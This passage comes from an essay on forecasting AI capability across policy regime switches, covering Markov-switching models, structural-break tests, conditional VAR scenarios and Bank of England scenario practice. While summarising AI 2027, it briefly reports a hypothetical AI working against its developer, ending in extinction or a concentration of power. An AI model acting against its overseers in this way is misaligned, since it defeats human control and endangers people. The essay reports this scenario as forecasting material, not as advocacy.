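P(switch in month t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × z_t))

Here z_t is the signal, b sets how strongly the chance of a switch depends on it, and a sets the chance when the signal is zero.

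For AI, the signal z could be capability, measured by the number of times the time horizon doubles from now on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is −3.48, which makes the chance of new restrictions 3% in the first month, and that b is 0.5. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the probability of restrictions within a year is 57%. If it doubles half as fast, the probability is 42%, and if capability has no effect (b = 0), it is 31%. Making the probability depend on capability corrects the simple adjustment to a no-slowdown forecast, which kept the probability of a slowdown fixed.

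Alternatively, the switch can happen automatically when some variable crosses a threshold, as in Davig and Leeper (2006), *Endogenous Monetary Policy Regime Change*. That would suit a government that has said in advance what would make it act. In either version, the forecaster has to estimate how strongly policy responds, which requires data on past switches or a good deal of confidence in their own judgment.

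### The forecasting record

Markov-switching models are better at recognising the current regime than at forecasting. Chauvet and Hamilton tested their method using only the figures published by each date, and judged that it performed quite well, especially if the forecaster waited for one more quarter of data before announcing a turning point. The NBER's official committee is slower. It took until July 2003 to announce that a recession had ended in November 2001, and its announcement for the previous recession was about as late.

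Regime-switching models have been disappointing at forecasting growth. Krolzig (2000), in *Predicting Markov-Switching Vector Autoregressive Processes*, estimated Hamilton's model on data up to 1984 and used it to forecast US output one to eight quarters ahead for 1985 to 1996. A linear model with no regimes, which predicts growth from its own recent values, did slightly better overall. Krolzig also reports that an earlier comparison, Clements and Krolzig (1998), *A comparison of the forecast performance of Markov-switching and threshold autoregressive models*, found no type of model consistently better. The earlier paper's explanation was that two-regime models of the business cycle are unstable over time.

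Krolzig got much better results for the 1990–91 recession with a three-regime model that used only data available before each forecast. However, economists had turned to a third regime because the two-regime model failed on data after 1984, so the choice of model benefited from hindsight. The result also covers only one recession.

Markov-switching models forecast only modestly better than linear models even when the data come from a Markov-switching process, so their failure on real data can't be due only to the economy not being a Markov chain. Bessec and Bouabdallah (2005), in *What Causes the Forecasting Failure of Markov-Switching Models?*, tested them on artificial data generated by such processes. Their average error was at most 12% lower than a linear model's, and the advantage vanished at longer horizons. On average, about 60% of the error came from failing to predict future regimes.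 Errors in estimating the parameters contributed 10–15%, most of the rest was random noise, and uncertainty about the current regime hardly mattered.

All these comparisons score a single best guess. A Markov-switching model also gives a distribution, which can have two peaks, one for each regime. Krolzig found that even where the best guesses were almost the same, the errors did not follow the normal curve that a linear model assumes, so the linear model's ranges would be misleading. The shape of the distribution matters a lot when the possible outcomes are far apart. In the earlier example of a model that may need a licence, even odds on two release dates is a good forecast.

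### Does the method work for AI policy?

The current regime is easier to identify in AI policy than in recessions, because governments publish most of their rules. In June 2026, everyone knew without a filter that Anthropic had withdrawn its models. Davig and Leeper's model likewise assumes that people know the current regime and are unsure only about future ones. But Bessec and Bouabdallah's results suggest that knowing the current regime improves forecasts little, because uncertainty about it caused little of the error and the next regime is still unknown.

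The filter may be more useful for enforcement, which officials can tighten or relax without announcing it. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a government is enforcing its chip rules strictly. The forecaster also thinks a strict government would announce a penalty in 40% of months and a lax one in 10%. After one month with a penalty, the probability of strict enforcement rises to 0.3 × 0.4 / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 63%. The inputs are invented, but lawyers and people in the chip trade could offer reasonable estimates.

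A forecaster should define policy regimes from laws, orders and enforcement, and estimate each regime's effect on capability separately. Inferring the regime from capability data, as Hamilton inferred recessions from output, would be a mistake. A two-state model fitted to Epoch AI's index would probably produce a slow regime and a fast one, but the switch between them would mark the arrival of reasoning models, not a change of policy.

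The most serious difficulty is the lack of past switches. There are few even for recessions. The 95% chance that an expansion continues was estimated from 183 quarters, in which the economy went from expansion to recession only ten times. With so few events, the usual 95% interval for the average length of an expansion runs from about two and a half years to nine and a half.

A new kind of AI law may have no precedent. If three years pass without one, a monthly probability of zero fits the record best, but a probability as high as 8% is still compatible with it at the usual 95% level, and would imply a 63% chance of such a law within the next year. The record provides even less information about what would happen under the law. Sims and Zha had a similar problem when they allowed for more regimes than their data needed. If a regime never occurred in the sample, its estimated behaviour came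 entirely from the assumptions they had made beforehand.

Defenders of the method can accept all this and reply that a forecaster should choose those assumptions carefully and state them openly. Bayesian statisticians call them an informative prior. Suppose one forecaster starts with a prior equivalent to having seen one switch in 33 months, or 3% a month. In a standard version of the calculation, the estimate after n further months with k switches is (1 + k)/(33 + n). Two years without a switch would lower it to 1.8% a month, and two years with one switch would raise it to 3.5%. A second forecaster, who starts from one switch in 100 months, would arrive at 0.8% or 1.6%. After two years of identical evidence, their estimates still differ by a factor of more than two. Stating the priors is useful because it shows what the forecasters disagree about, but the data will take many years to settle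 the disagreement.

The defenders also suggest using a few broad regimes. Governments have tightened and loosened rules on AI and chips before, so a forecaster can count those changes even though a specific measure, such as a licensing law for AI models, may be new. Fewer regimes also mean fewer numbers to estimate, since m regimes need m × (m − 1) transition probabilities, which is two for two regimes and twelve for four. However, a broad regime groups together rules with very different effects. A ban on releases and a cut in the supply of computing power would both count as tighter rules, though the ban need not slow progress in the best models at all. Using three regimes, for permissive rules, limits on release and limits on development, would separate these two cases and still need only six transition probabilities.

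With so little data, these models are more useful for working out what beliefs about policy imply than for estimating the odds of a switch. They are especially useful for showing how reversals affect a forecast. Suppose governments tighten the rules with probability 3% a month, and that tighter rules halve the rate of progress. If governments undo them with probability 30% a month, the tighter rules last a little over three months on average, are in force 9% of the time in the long run, and reduce average progress by less than 5%. If the chance of reversal is only 3% a month, the tighter rules last almost three years on average, are in force half the time, and reduce average progress by a quarter. A forecast several years ahead should therefore give as much attention to the chance that governments will reverse a restriction as to the chance that they will impose one.

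## Detecting a break after it happens and adapting the forecast

To estimate the probability of a policy switch, a forecaster needs either a history of past switches or strong prior beliefs. Some forecasters prefer not to estimate it. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, observe that political, legal and technological changes can all break a forecasting model, and that people usually understand such breaks better afterwards than at the time. On this view, a forecaster will be wrong when the rules change and should concentrate on correcting the forecast soon afterwards.

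### Testing for a break

The oldest standard test is Gregory Chow's, from 1960. The analyst picks a date, fits a model to all the data, and then fits it separately to the data before and after that date. The test statistic is

F = ((S − S₁ − S₂) / k) / ((S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k))

Here S is the sum of squared errors when one model covers the whole period, S₁ and S₂ are the sums for the two parts, k is the number of coefficients in the model and n is the number of observations. Fitting the two parts separately never increases the total squared error, so the analyst checks whether the reduction is larger than chance would produce.

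The analyst must choose the break date without looking at the data, because picking the point where the graph seems to bend will find breaks in pure noise. If the date is unknown, the conventional solution, according to *Break-Point Date Estimation for Nonstationary Autoregressive and Predictive Regression Models* (2023), is a test that Andrews proposed in 1993. The analyst computes a Chow-type statistic at every date except those near the ends of the sample, takes the largest, and compares it with a higher threshold. For a change in one coefficient, the usual 5% threshold rises from 3.84 to about 8.7, so the change must be about three times its standard error instead of twice.

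Bai and Perron extended this to several breaks. For a given number of breaks, their method finds the dates that minimise the total squared error. Trying every combination would take too long, since there are over 70 million ways to place five breaks among 100 observations. But those observations contain only 5,050 unbroken segments, so the computer calculates each segment's error once and uses the results to find the best combination. The analyst adds breaks as long as each one improves the fit by more than chance would.

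A break in an index can also come from how its parts combine. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) distinguishes changes in the common factor behind many series from changes in the equation that uses this factor to forecast. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is such a factor, so a change in what the benchmarks measure could look like a change in AI progress.

### Why a shifted mean does the most damage

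Clements and Hendry consider unanticipated location shifts, which are changes in the average level or growth rate of a series, the main cause of forecast failure. A location shift pushes every forecast off in the same direction. They contrast this with the many errors from omitted variables, faulty data or badly estimated coefficients that scatter forecasts on both sides of the outcome and so average out.

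Many economic models are especially vulnerable because they assume that a series returns to some long-run level. A simple example is

y_t = μ + 0.5 × (y_{t−1} − μ) + e_t

where μ is the long-run level and e_t is a random shock. Apart from the shock, the series closes half of its distance from μ each period. If μ moves and the forecaster doesn't notice, the model keeps predicting a return to the old level.

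Two common ways to adapt a forecast after a break are differencing and intercept correction. Differencing models changes instead of levels, so the forecast no longer depends on the long-run level. The simplest version forecasts that the next value will equal the last one. Intercept correction keeps the model but adds its latest error to the next forecast.

Suppose the series has stayed at 10, the forecaster's value for μ, and then rises to 15. Perhaps μ has risen permanently to 20, in which case the series will continue to 17.5, 18.75 and 19.4 if there are no more shocks. Or perhaps μ is still 10 and a one-off shock added 5, in which case the series will fall back to 12.5, 11.25 and 10.6. The table gives the errors (outcome minus forecast), starting with the period in which the series reached 15.

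| Forecast | Errors if μ has risen to 20 | Errors after a one-off shock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged model | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 0, 0, 0 |
| Last value | 5, 2.5, 1.25, 0.6 | 5, −2.5, −1.25, −0.6 |
| Model plus its latest error | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 5, −5, 0, 0 |

After a lasting shift, intercept correction recovers in one period and the last-value forecast halves its error each period, while the unchanged model never recovers. But after a one-off shock, intercept correction produces a second error as large as the first. A forecaster who has just seen the 15 can't tell whether it is a lasting shift or a one-off shock.

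The remedies also make forecasts less accurate when μ doesn't change. If the shocks have variance σ², the variance of the forecast error is then σ² for the unchanged model, 1.33σ² for the last value and 2σ² for the intercept correction. The correction therefore improves the forecasts only if the shift would otherwise bias each one by more than σ. Adding the average of the last m errors, instead of just the latest, cuts the extra variance to σ²/m, but the average includes errors from before the shift until m periods have passed.

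None of the methods avoids the first error of 5. They help only with forecasts made after a switch, so they can't protect a year-ahead AI forecast made today from a rule that changes next month.

For a growing series, the counterpart of the last-value forecast assumes that the next change will equal the last one. This method also adapts to a new growth rate, but it is very noisy. In Epoch AI's data, the record on the ECI rose by 0.3 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro in the autumn of 2025, a rate of under 2 points a year. It then rose by 2.8 points in six weeks, a rate of 24 points a year. Anyone using this method on AI would have to average over many releases.

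### Wages and prices under Thatcher

Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, tested the remedies on British earnings, prices and unemployment. They estimated a model on data through 1979, the year Margaret Thatcher came to power, and used it to forecast through early 1993. The recession of 1979–81 and the new government's policies may have changed the long-run relationship between the three series, so this comes close to testing forecasts across a policy switch. The paper's averages and standard deviations imply the following typical (root-mean-square) errors for earnings.

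| Forecast of earnings | One year ahead | Three years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model with the long-run relationship | 5.2% | 9.6% |
| Same, plus its latest error | 4.5% | 12.6% |
| Same, plus the average of its last four errors | 3.2% | 9.0% |
| Model in differences | 3.2% | 7.5% |

The unadjusted model fitted the data up to 1979 better than the model in differences did, but forecast worse. Adding the latest error to the forecast cut the average three-year error from about 9% to 3%, but made the forecasts so erratic that they were less accurate overall. Adding the average of four errors worked much better. The model in differences did at least as well as nearly every other method because it included no long-run relationship that could be wrong. *Forecasting* (2020), an encyclopedic review, likewise notes that naive methods of this kind are often hard to beat.

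### How much old data to keep

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) show in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* that a forecaster who has found a break can do better by keeping some of the data from before it than by discarding all of it. The earlier data bias the estimate, but the larger sample reduces its random error.

The simplest case is estimating an average that has shifted by δ, from observations with noise of standard deviation σ. If the forecaster uses n₁ observations from before the break and n₂ from after it, the expected squared error of the estimate is

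(n₁δ / (n₁ + n₂))² + σ² / (n₁ + n₂)

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the sampling variance. With four new observations and σ = 1, using only the new data gives a mean squared error of 0.25. Adding four old observations lowers this to 0.19 if the shift is 0.5, but adding even one raises it to 0.36 if the shift is 2. In this example, including old data reduces the error only if the shift is smaller than about 1.1σ.

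Nobody knows the size of the shift in advance. *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks* shows that the best window also depends on the direction of the break and on which coefficients it affects. One compromise is to average the forecasts from several windows, which doesn't require a break date. For AI, the trade-off suggests keeping most of the old trend after a minor rule change, because an estimate based on only a handful of new releases would be much noisier.

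### The record in economics

Breaks are common in economic data, but detecting them does not necessarily lead to much better forecasts. Stock and Watson, in *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations*, tested 76 monthly US series and the 5,700 forecasting relationships between pairs of them, and found widespread instability. They also compared sixteen forecasting models and found that those with coefficients that adapt over time had only limited success in improving on those with fixed or regularly re-estimated coefficients.

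A change in coefficients does not always make forecasts worse. In the earlier example, if the series began to close 80% of its distance from μ each period instead of half, forecasts made while it was near μ would be almost as accurate as before. Forecasts can also get worse without any change in the coefficients if the shocks become larger. It therefore makes sense to track recent forecast errors as well as test for breaks.

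The pandemic showed the danger of adapting a forecast too readily. US output fell by about 8% in the second quarter of 2020 and rose by about 8% in the third, so extrapolating the fall would have predicted a second collapse. Lenza and Primiceri, in *How to Estimate a VAR after March 2020*, treated the episode as a temporary increase in the size of shocks. Their model estimates how much larger the shocks were in each of the first three months and how quickly they shrank afterwards, and gives the extreme months less weight. They found that dropping those months may be acceptable for estimating the coefficients, but greatly understates the uncertainty of forecasts.

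A temporary ban on AI releases calls for similar treatment. A forecaster who re-estimated the trend from the months of the ban would predict stagnation. It would be better to give those months little weight and widen the range of the forecast to allow for another ban.

### The acceleration of 2024

AI capability also had a large break in 2024. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI fitted eight candidate curves to four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

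Epoch AI compared the curves using expanding-window validation. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured how well the curve predicted later results, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main score was the prediction error over the following six months. That error is a better guide for forecasters than the fit to past data, because a flexible curve can match the past closely and still forecast badly.

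Three of the four measures had accelerated. The best forecasts for these came from separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with the reasoning line starting higher and rising two to three times as fast. But Epoch AI separated the two groups knowing how important reasoning models had become, which a forecaster in early 2024 could not have known. For each measure, some of the accelerating curves also did well, so we can't tell from the study whether progress has settled at a new rate or is still speeding up.

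WeirdML was the exception, with a single straight line fitting it best. It allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on these conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so the acceleration may be smaller in other kinds of work.

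In a separate analysis of data up to December 2025, Epoch AI looked for a single change in the ECI's growth rate. Using the 17 models that had set a record, it tried 5,000 possible dates and chose the one with the smallest squared error. That date was 8 April 2024, when growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

The evidence for a bend is good but not overwhelming. Epoch AI put the odds in its favour at 13.5 to 1 using AIC, a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters, and 5.7 to 1 using BIC, which penalises them more heavily. With only 17 observations, the usual small-sample correction would reduce the AIC odds to between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, depending on how one counts parameters. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the model with a bend had the better AIC in 90% of the samples.

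The date is much less certain. In 90% of the resampled datasets it fell between March 2023 and August 2024, and the ratio of the new growth rate to the old ranged from 1.3 to 3.1. That range of dates ends just before the first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024. They may still have caused the break, because the method could have misdated it. The method forces the two lines to meet, whereas Epoch AI's later work found a jump as well as a change in slope. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the reasoning line starts almost 5 points above the non-reasoning one. The two lines cross in February 2024 when extended backwards, so a model that allows no jump would put the bend months too early.

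The cause was probably technical, since developers adopted reasoning, more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning at about the same time. But the range of dates also includes the tightening of US chip controls in October 2023 and the EU AI Act's entry into force in August 2024, so someone looking for policy effects could have attributed the break to either. A break test can show that progress changed, but the date alone is poor evidence of the cause.

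### How many releases pass before a break shows

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind the ECI, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested how quickly a break can be detected. In simulated data with moderate noise, they detected a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months, but their method also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. If doublings occur in 10% of the periods a forecaster examines, and the method catches 90% of them, only 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.9 × 0.38) = 21% of alarms would be correct. On real data, they found that growth had risen by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, just short of the factor of 2 they required for an alarm.

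A rough calculation with Epoch AI's figures gives a longer delay. Since September 2024, a new model has set a record on the ECI about every 53 days (d = 0.145 years), and these models have typically been about 1.2 points from the trend line (σ). Epoch AI's range for the growth rate before the 2024 break implies a standard error of about 1.5 points a year (s). After n new records, the standard error of the estimated change in growth is roughly

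√( σ² / (d² × (1² + 2² + … + n²)) + s² )

The actual change was about 7.1 points a year. The table compares it with this standard error.

| New records since the break | Time since the break | Change divided by its standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 1.8 |
| 3 | 5 months | 2.7 |
| 4 | 7 months | 3.3 |
| 5 | 9 months | 3.8 |

If the date of the break is unknown and the ratio must reach about three, the break should be detectable after four or five records, or seven to nine months. This roughly matches what happened. With hindsight, the non-reasoning trend gave a 90% range of 127 to 138 for a new record in September 2024, so o1-mini's 136.6 was unusually high but still within the range. The first model clearly above the range was o1 in December, which scored 142.7 when the upper limit was about 139. It was the fifth record since Epoch AI's April date and came eight months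 after that date.

Other indicators may give an earlier signal. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looked at revenue, researchers' productivity and the price of computing power as well as benchmarks. Todd judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to greatly speed up progress.

Forecasters usually know when a policy rule changed, so the ratio needs to reach only about two. For the 2024 break, it would have reached that by the third record. But the effect may not start on the day the rule changes. For instance, companies that can't buy new chips can keep using the ones they own.

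Small effects are much harder to detect. A rule that slowed progress by a tenth would lower the current growth rate of 14 points a year by about 1.4 points, and the current rate has a standard error of about 0.6. If the date of the slowdown were known, detecting it would take about eleven records, or more than a year and a half, and longer if slower progress made records rarer. The government may well have changed the rule again by then. If the date were unknown, the slowdown might never be detectable in this index, however many models came out afterwards.

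## Making a separate forecast for each policy scenario

Break detection helps only after the rules have changed. Scenario forecasters make forecasts for possible policies beforehand, so that when a government acts, they already have a forecast for a similar policy.

Making a separate forecast for each policy scenario is more useful to people who have to prepare for a policy change than to people who want to know whether one is coming. Sarma and colleagues compare it to defence planning, where planners prepare a response to a war over Taiwan even though they disagree about how likely one is. The RAND review recommends treating forecasts of very capable AI the same way, and deciding in advance which events should make officials revisit their plans. One of its examples is an AI becoming able to complete software projects of several weeks on its own. If METR's trend continues, models could reach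 two-week tasks within about four months, at least where a program can check the answers.

### With or without probabilities

Scenarios can be useful without precise probabilities. Suppose a company depends on one AI model and could spend $1 million on making its software work with a second. If the government orders the first model off the market, the preparation saves the company $5 million. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of such an order is above 20%. Managers who disagree about whether the chance is 30% or 60% can still agree to prepare.

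Planners need a better estimate if they think the chance is close to 20%. Convergence Analysis, a research group that recommends scenario planning for AI governance, accepts that planners have to decide which scenarios are more likely. An ideal strategy would work in every scenario, but most strategies work in only some.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) does not assign likelihoods to its scenarios. It argues that when even the range of outcomes is unknown, collecting more data or calculating probabilities can't resolve the uncertainty. But a department that prepares for one scenario and neglects another has implicitly weighted them, so it might as well write the weights down.

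### Fixing the path of one variable

Economists formalize scenario forecasting with a vector autoregression (VAR), a set of equations that predicts each of several variables from the past values of all of them. In *Conditional Forecasts in Dynamic Multivariate Models*, Waggoner and Zha (1998) fix the future path of one variable, such as the central bank's interest rate, and derive the likely paths of the others.

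In a VAR, the future value of any variable is a forecast that assumes no new shocks, plus the effects of whatever shocks arrive. Fixing a path therefore fixes what the shocks must add up to:

R′ε = r

Here ε is the list of future shocks, R records how strongly each one moves the fixed variable, and r is the gap between the fixed path and the no-shock forecast. Many combinations of shocks would usually close the gap. If the shocks are independent and each follows a standard normal curve, the most likely combination is the one with the smallest sum of squares:

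ε* = R(R′R)⁻¹r

Take an invented example with two variables, the strictness of AI rules (on some index) and the best model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A technical shock, a, raises capability by 3 points and makes the rules stricter by 2, because governments react to it. A policy shock, b, makes the rules stricter by 1 and lowers capability by 1. Relative to the no-shock forecast for next year,

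strictness = 2a + b

capability = 3a − b

Now fix strictness at 2.5.

1. R is (2, 1), so R′R = 2² + 1² = 5.
2. The most likely shocks are a = 2 × 2.5/5 = 1 and b = 1 × 2.5/5 = 0.5.
3. Capability is then 3 × 1 − 0.5 = 2.5 points above the no-shock forecast.

Capability is higher under strict rules, even though they slow progress, because rapid progress is the most likely reason for adopting them. A four-year path would work the same way, with four conditions and eight shocks.

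Nobody knows a variable's future path exactly, so Waggoner and Zha also allow conditions that keep it within a range. The forecaster simulates many futures and keeps those that satisfy the condition. For AI, a 20% to 40% fall in chip exports is a more sensible condition than a fall of exactly 30%.

Waggoner and Zha tested the method on the US economy, using monthly data on six variables from 1959 to 1980 and the actual interest rates from 1981 to 1984. When they treated the model's estimated coefficients as exact, the forecasts missed inflation and unemployment by a wide margin in every year. Allowing for uncertainty in the coefficients shifted and widened the forecasts, and most outcomes then fell within or close to the 68% range.

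That model had 474 coefficients and used 22 years of monthly data. Epoch AI had 17 record-setting AI models to work with when it searched for a break in the ECI, so anyone who wants to build a similar model to forecast AI will have to set most of the coefficients by judgment.

### Why the cause of the path matters

Waggoner and Zha prove that a forecast of this kind doesn't depend on how the analyst separates the shocks. The analyst needs only correlations to make the forecast, which is convenient for prediction but makes it dangerous to use the forecast to choose a policy.

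Antolin-Diaz, Petrella and Rubio-Ramírez (2018), in *Structural Scenario Analysis with SVARs*, show that the forecast for a policy scenario can depend on what is assumed to cause the policy. They asked what would happen to US output and inflation if the Federal Reserve's interest rate fell to 1% and stayed there for two years. When they fixed only the interest rate path, output and inflation both came out lower than in the unconditional forecast, because the Fed usually keeps rates low when the economy is weak. Both came out higher when they required monetary policy shocks to produce the same path.

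The same thing happens in the AI example. If a policy shock alone makes the rules stricter by 2.5, then *a* stays at its average of zero, *b* is 2.5, and capability ends up 2.5 points below the no-shock forecast instead of 2.5 above it. That five-point difference equals more than four months of progress at the recent rate.

An investor who hears that the rules will be strict next year should expect the gain, but a minister deciding whether to make them strict should expect the loss. If a scenario begins with governments tightening the rules, its writers should explain why the governments did it, so that readers know which outcome to expect.

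The minister's forecast needs more assumptions, because the forecaster has to separate past policy changes that were reactions to events from those that were not. Antolin-Diaz and his co-authors do this partly by using history. For example, they assume that a policy shock was the largest cause of the unexpected movement in US interest rates in late 1979. Someone forecasting AI would have to judge how much the June 2026 order to withdraw Anthropic's models was a reaction to what those models could do.

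### How large a change the model can take

Either calculation can fail if the policy is so unusual that people start to behave differently, a problem that economists call the Lucas critique. Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, offer a test:

test statistic = effect of the policy shocks / usual standard deviation of such effects

If the absolute value of the result is near or above 2, people may conclude that the regime has changed, and the model may stop working. In the AI example, a policy shock of 2.5 fails the test.

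Leeper and Zha tried this in an artificial economy where the money supply grows by about 3% a year in one regime and 13% in the other, and the public has to work out which one is in force. The table shows effects on output after four years, in standard deviations. The last column is the error a fixed-regime model would make because people's beliefs had changed.

| Monthly policy shocks | Test statistic | Effect of changed beliefs |
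| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.67 for 48 months | 3.45 | −3.50 |
| 0.33 for 48 months | 1.61 | −0.63 |
| 8 for 4 months, then none | 0.22 | −0.17 |
| 0.67 for 48 months, with more similar regimes | 3.32 | −0.06 |

The four months of huge shocks had the same total as 48 months of shocks at 0.67, but worsened the forecast much less. People quickly decided that the regime had changed, then changed their minds when the shocks stopped. Under the smaller, lasting shocks, the probability they gave to the old regime fell from 98% to 4%. The last row is a false alarm, because the two regimes were too alike for the shocks to change anyone's beliefs.

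By analogy, a three-week ban on a model may disrupt a long-range AI forecast less than a mild rule that companies expect to last. However, Leeper and Zha assume that people start out confident that the current regime will last, and warn that their test can mislead when they aren't. AI companies have little reason to be that confident about today's rules.

Antolin-Diaz and his co-authors propose a broader measure that covers every shock in a scenario. It expresses how unusual the shocks are as the bias of a coin, where 0.5 is a fair coin and an ordinary set of shocks. If the scenario changes only the average shocks, the formula reduces to

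q = ½ × (1 + √(1 − e^(−S/n)))

where S is the sum of the squared average shocks and n is the number of shocks. In the AI example, strict rules from the most likely mix of causes give q = 0.84, while strict rules from a policy shock alone give 0.99, a value that Antolin-Diaz and colleagues regard as a sign of a quite unlikely scenario.

### The Bank of England tries scenarios

The Bank of England seriously underestimated how much the energy crisis after Russia's invasion of Ukraine would raise UK inflation, according to Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting*. In 2023 the Bank commissioned Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. When the review came out in April 2024, the Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all twelve recommendations.

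investingLive's *BoE Gov. Bailey committed to acting on Bernake's recommendations* (2024) lists the main ones. Bernanke advised the Bank to give less prominence to its central forecast, which assumes that interest rates will follow market expectations, and to add scenarios about topical risks. The Bank should also drop its fan charts, which show a range of outcomes around the central forecast, and replace or overhaul its main model. Bernanke warned, too, that adjusting the forecast a little each quarter may slow the recognition of bigger structural changes.

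In April 2026, with the Iran war making energy prices very uncertain, the Bank published three scenarios and no central forecast. In scenario A, energy prices follow the futures market, households cut back, and inflation peaks at a little over 3.5% (Reuters, 2026). Scenario B has a more persistent energy shock and moderate knock-on effects on wages and prices. In scenario C, energy prices are at about the 95th percentile of what options markets implied, and the knock-on effects are stronger.

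Alan Taylor, a member of the committee that sets interest rates, pointed out in his June speech *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026) that energy prices and knock-on effects both get worse from A to C, so readers can't tell which one causes the difference. He therefore plotted all nine combinations of the two. Energy prices accounted for most of the variation in the first year, and the knock-on effects mattered mainly in the second and third. AI scenarios that tighten chip rules and release rules together have the same problem.

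Taylor also argued that a central forecast exists whether or not the Bank publishes it, because every scenario departs from some baseline, and an error in the baseline carries over into all of them. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report July 2026* (2026) again included a central projection, alongside scenarios. Other reforms were slower. In June, Taylor said the rebuilding of the models was unfinished, and he was still urging the Bank to rethink its reliance on market interest rates, which had predicted actual rates very poorly for 20 years.

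### How AI scenarios treat policy

Most of *AI 2027* follows a single path, on which governments do little to restrain AI. The AI Futures Project says on its *About Us* page that major government intervention is unlikely before someone builds an automated research engineer, which happens around April 2027 in the scenario. After that, the group expects governments to consider extreme moves. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 is at least a partial counterexample, though it was brief.

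The scenario then splits over whether the leading American company slows down after finding signs that its AI is working against it. One ending is human extinction and the other is an irreversible concentration of power, but many others are possible. The group has run more than 30 tabletop exercises from the same starting point. Most ended with superintelligence, some included an invasion of Taiwan, and a few included a world war.

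Policy has a much larger role in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. Its authors call it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the US and China agree to prevent runaway AI progress and verify that both comply, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. This gives forecasters one date with the deal and one without it, but not an estimate of how well such a deal would work, because the scenario assumes that it succeeds. Even with the delay, only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

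The UK government's scenarios leave out any intervention by the UK so that departments can test a proposed policy against scenarios that don't already include it. The US Congressional Budget Office leaves out future laws for much the same reason. The UK scenarios do include other countries' policies. In one of the five, international standards keep AI systems mostly secure, and in another, developers neglect safety as they race each other. But GO-Science's questions about the pace of progress cover computing power, data and algorithms, not legal limits, so a reader who wants to know how a US licensing law would affect capability will have to estimate that separately.

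Policy can also result from events within a scenario. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, has five scenarios with two endings each, based on how fast AI improves and how few organisations control it. In one ending, criminals use freely available models for a wave of cyberattacks, and the US, the EU and China then ban the open publication of models above a certain size. This reflects how alarming events provoke rules, but readers can't separate the effect of the ban from the effects of the attacks that led to it. Antolin-Diaz and his co-authors tried to solve this problem.

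### Vivid stories

A detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely. If a scenario has ten steps and each has a 90% chance given the ones before, the whole scenario has a 35% chance. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when someone rates a combination of events as more likely than one of those events alone.

Writing out a scenario step by step is useful because it exposes contradictions that a single number would hide, but it gives no reason to believe the details. Forecasters can keep this benefit and reduce the risk of trusting the details too much by assigning probabilities to the few features that matter, such as whether a licensing law passes by a certain date, and treating the rest as illustration.

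The number of scenarios can mislead people too. Taylor cites a warning from Charles Goodhart, a former member of the same committee, that people tend to take the middle of three scenarios as the central forecast. Taylor suggests varying the number of scenarios and giving the public some guidance on probabilities.

### Scoring a scenario that didn't happen

Critics also object, fairly, that a set of scenarios without probabilities can't be scored as a whole, because its writers never said any outcome was unlikely. But if the forecasts come from a model, anyone can put in the policy that actually occurred and compare the resulting forecast with what happened. Clark and McCracken (2015), in *Evaluating Conditional Forecasts from Vector Autoregressions*, study how to test such forecasts for bias, efficiency and accuracy.

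The Bank of England used this approach in its first Forecast Evaluation Report, in January 2026. Its staff took the models behind the August 2021 forecast and replaced the assumed paths for energy prices, interest rates, exchange rates and fiscal policy with the actual ones. Taylor says that changes in energy prices and other global factors explain much of the largest error in the inflation forecast. But the staff estimated part of the global contribution by examining the inflation figures afterwards, and forecasters can explain away almost any error if they may adjust for causes they identify in hindsight.

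AI scenario writers and no-slowdown forecasters could both avoid this by publishing their estimates of policy's effects in advance. A general rule would be best, for example that a 30% cut in computing power slows growth in the ECI by a given number of points a year, because anyone could then apply it to the cut that actually happened. A story with two endings doesn't provide such a rule, so if governments do something in between, readers have to guess what the writers would have forecast.

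### When the set leaves out what happens

The scenarios may not include the course that policy actually takes. The Bank's February 2026 forecast put April inflation at 2.0%. It was 2.8%, almost entirely because of energy costs, and the Bank published its scenarios for the energy shock only after the war had begun. One reader of *AI 2040* complained that it considers many possibilities but not a US government takeover of the AI companies, even though the reader saw strong political motives for one.

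Writers can't cover every possible scenario. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Kilian and colleagues with 14 uncertain factors, whose possible values combine into more than 15 million scenarios. The researchers used experts' forecasts to find four representative clusters, but the clusters are only as reliable as those forecasts. The UK government's original set of scenarios, from 2023, began with 32 combinations. Its developers removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the final five.

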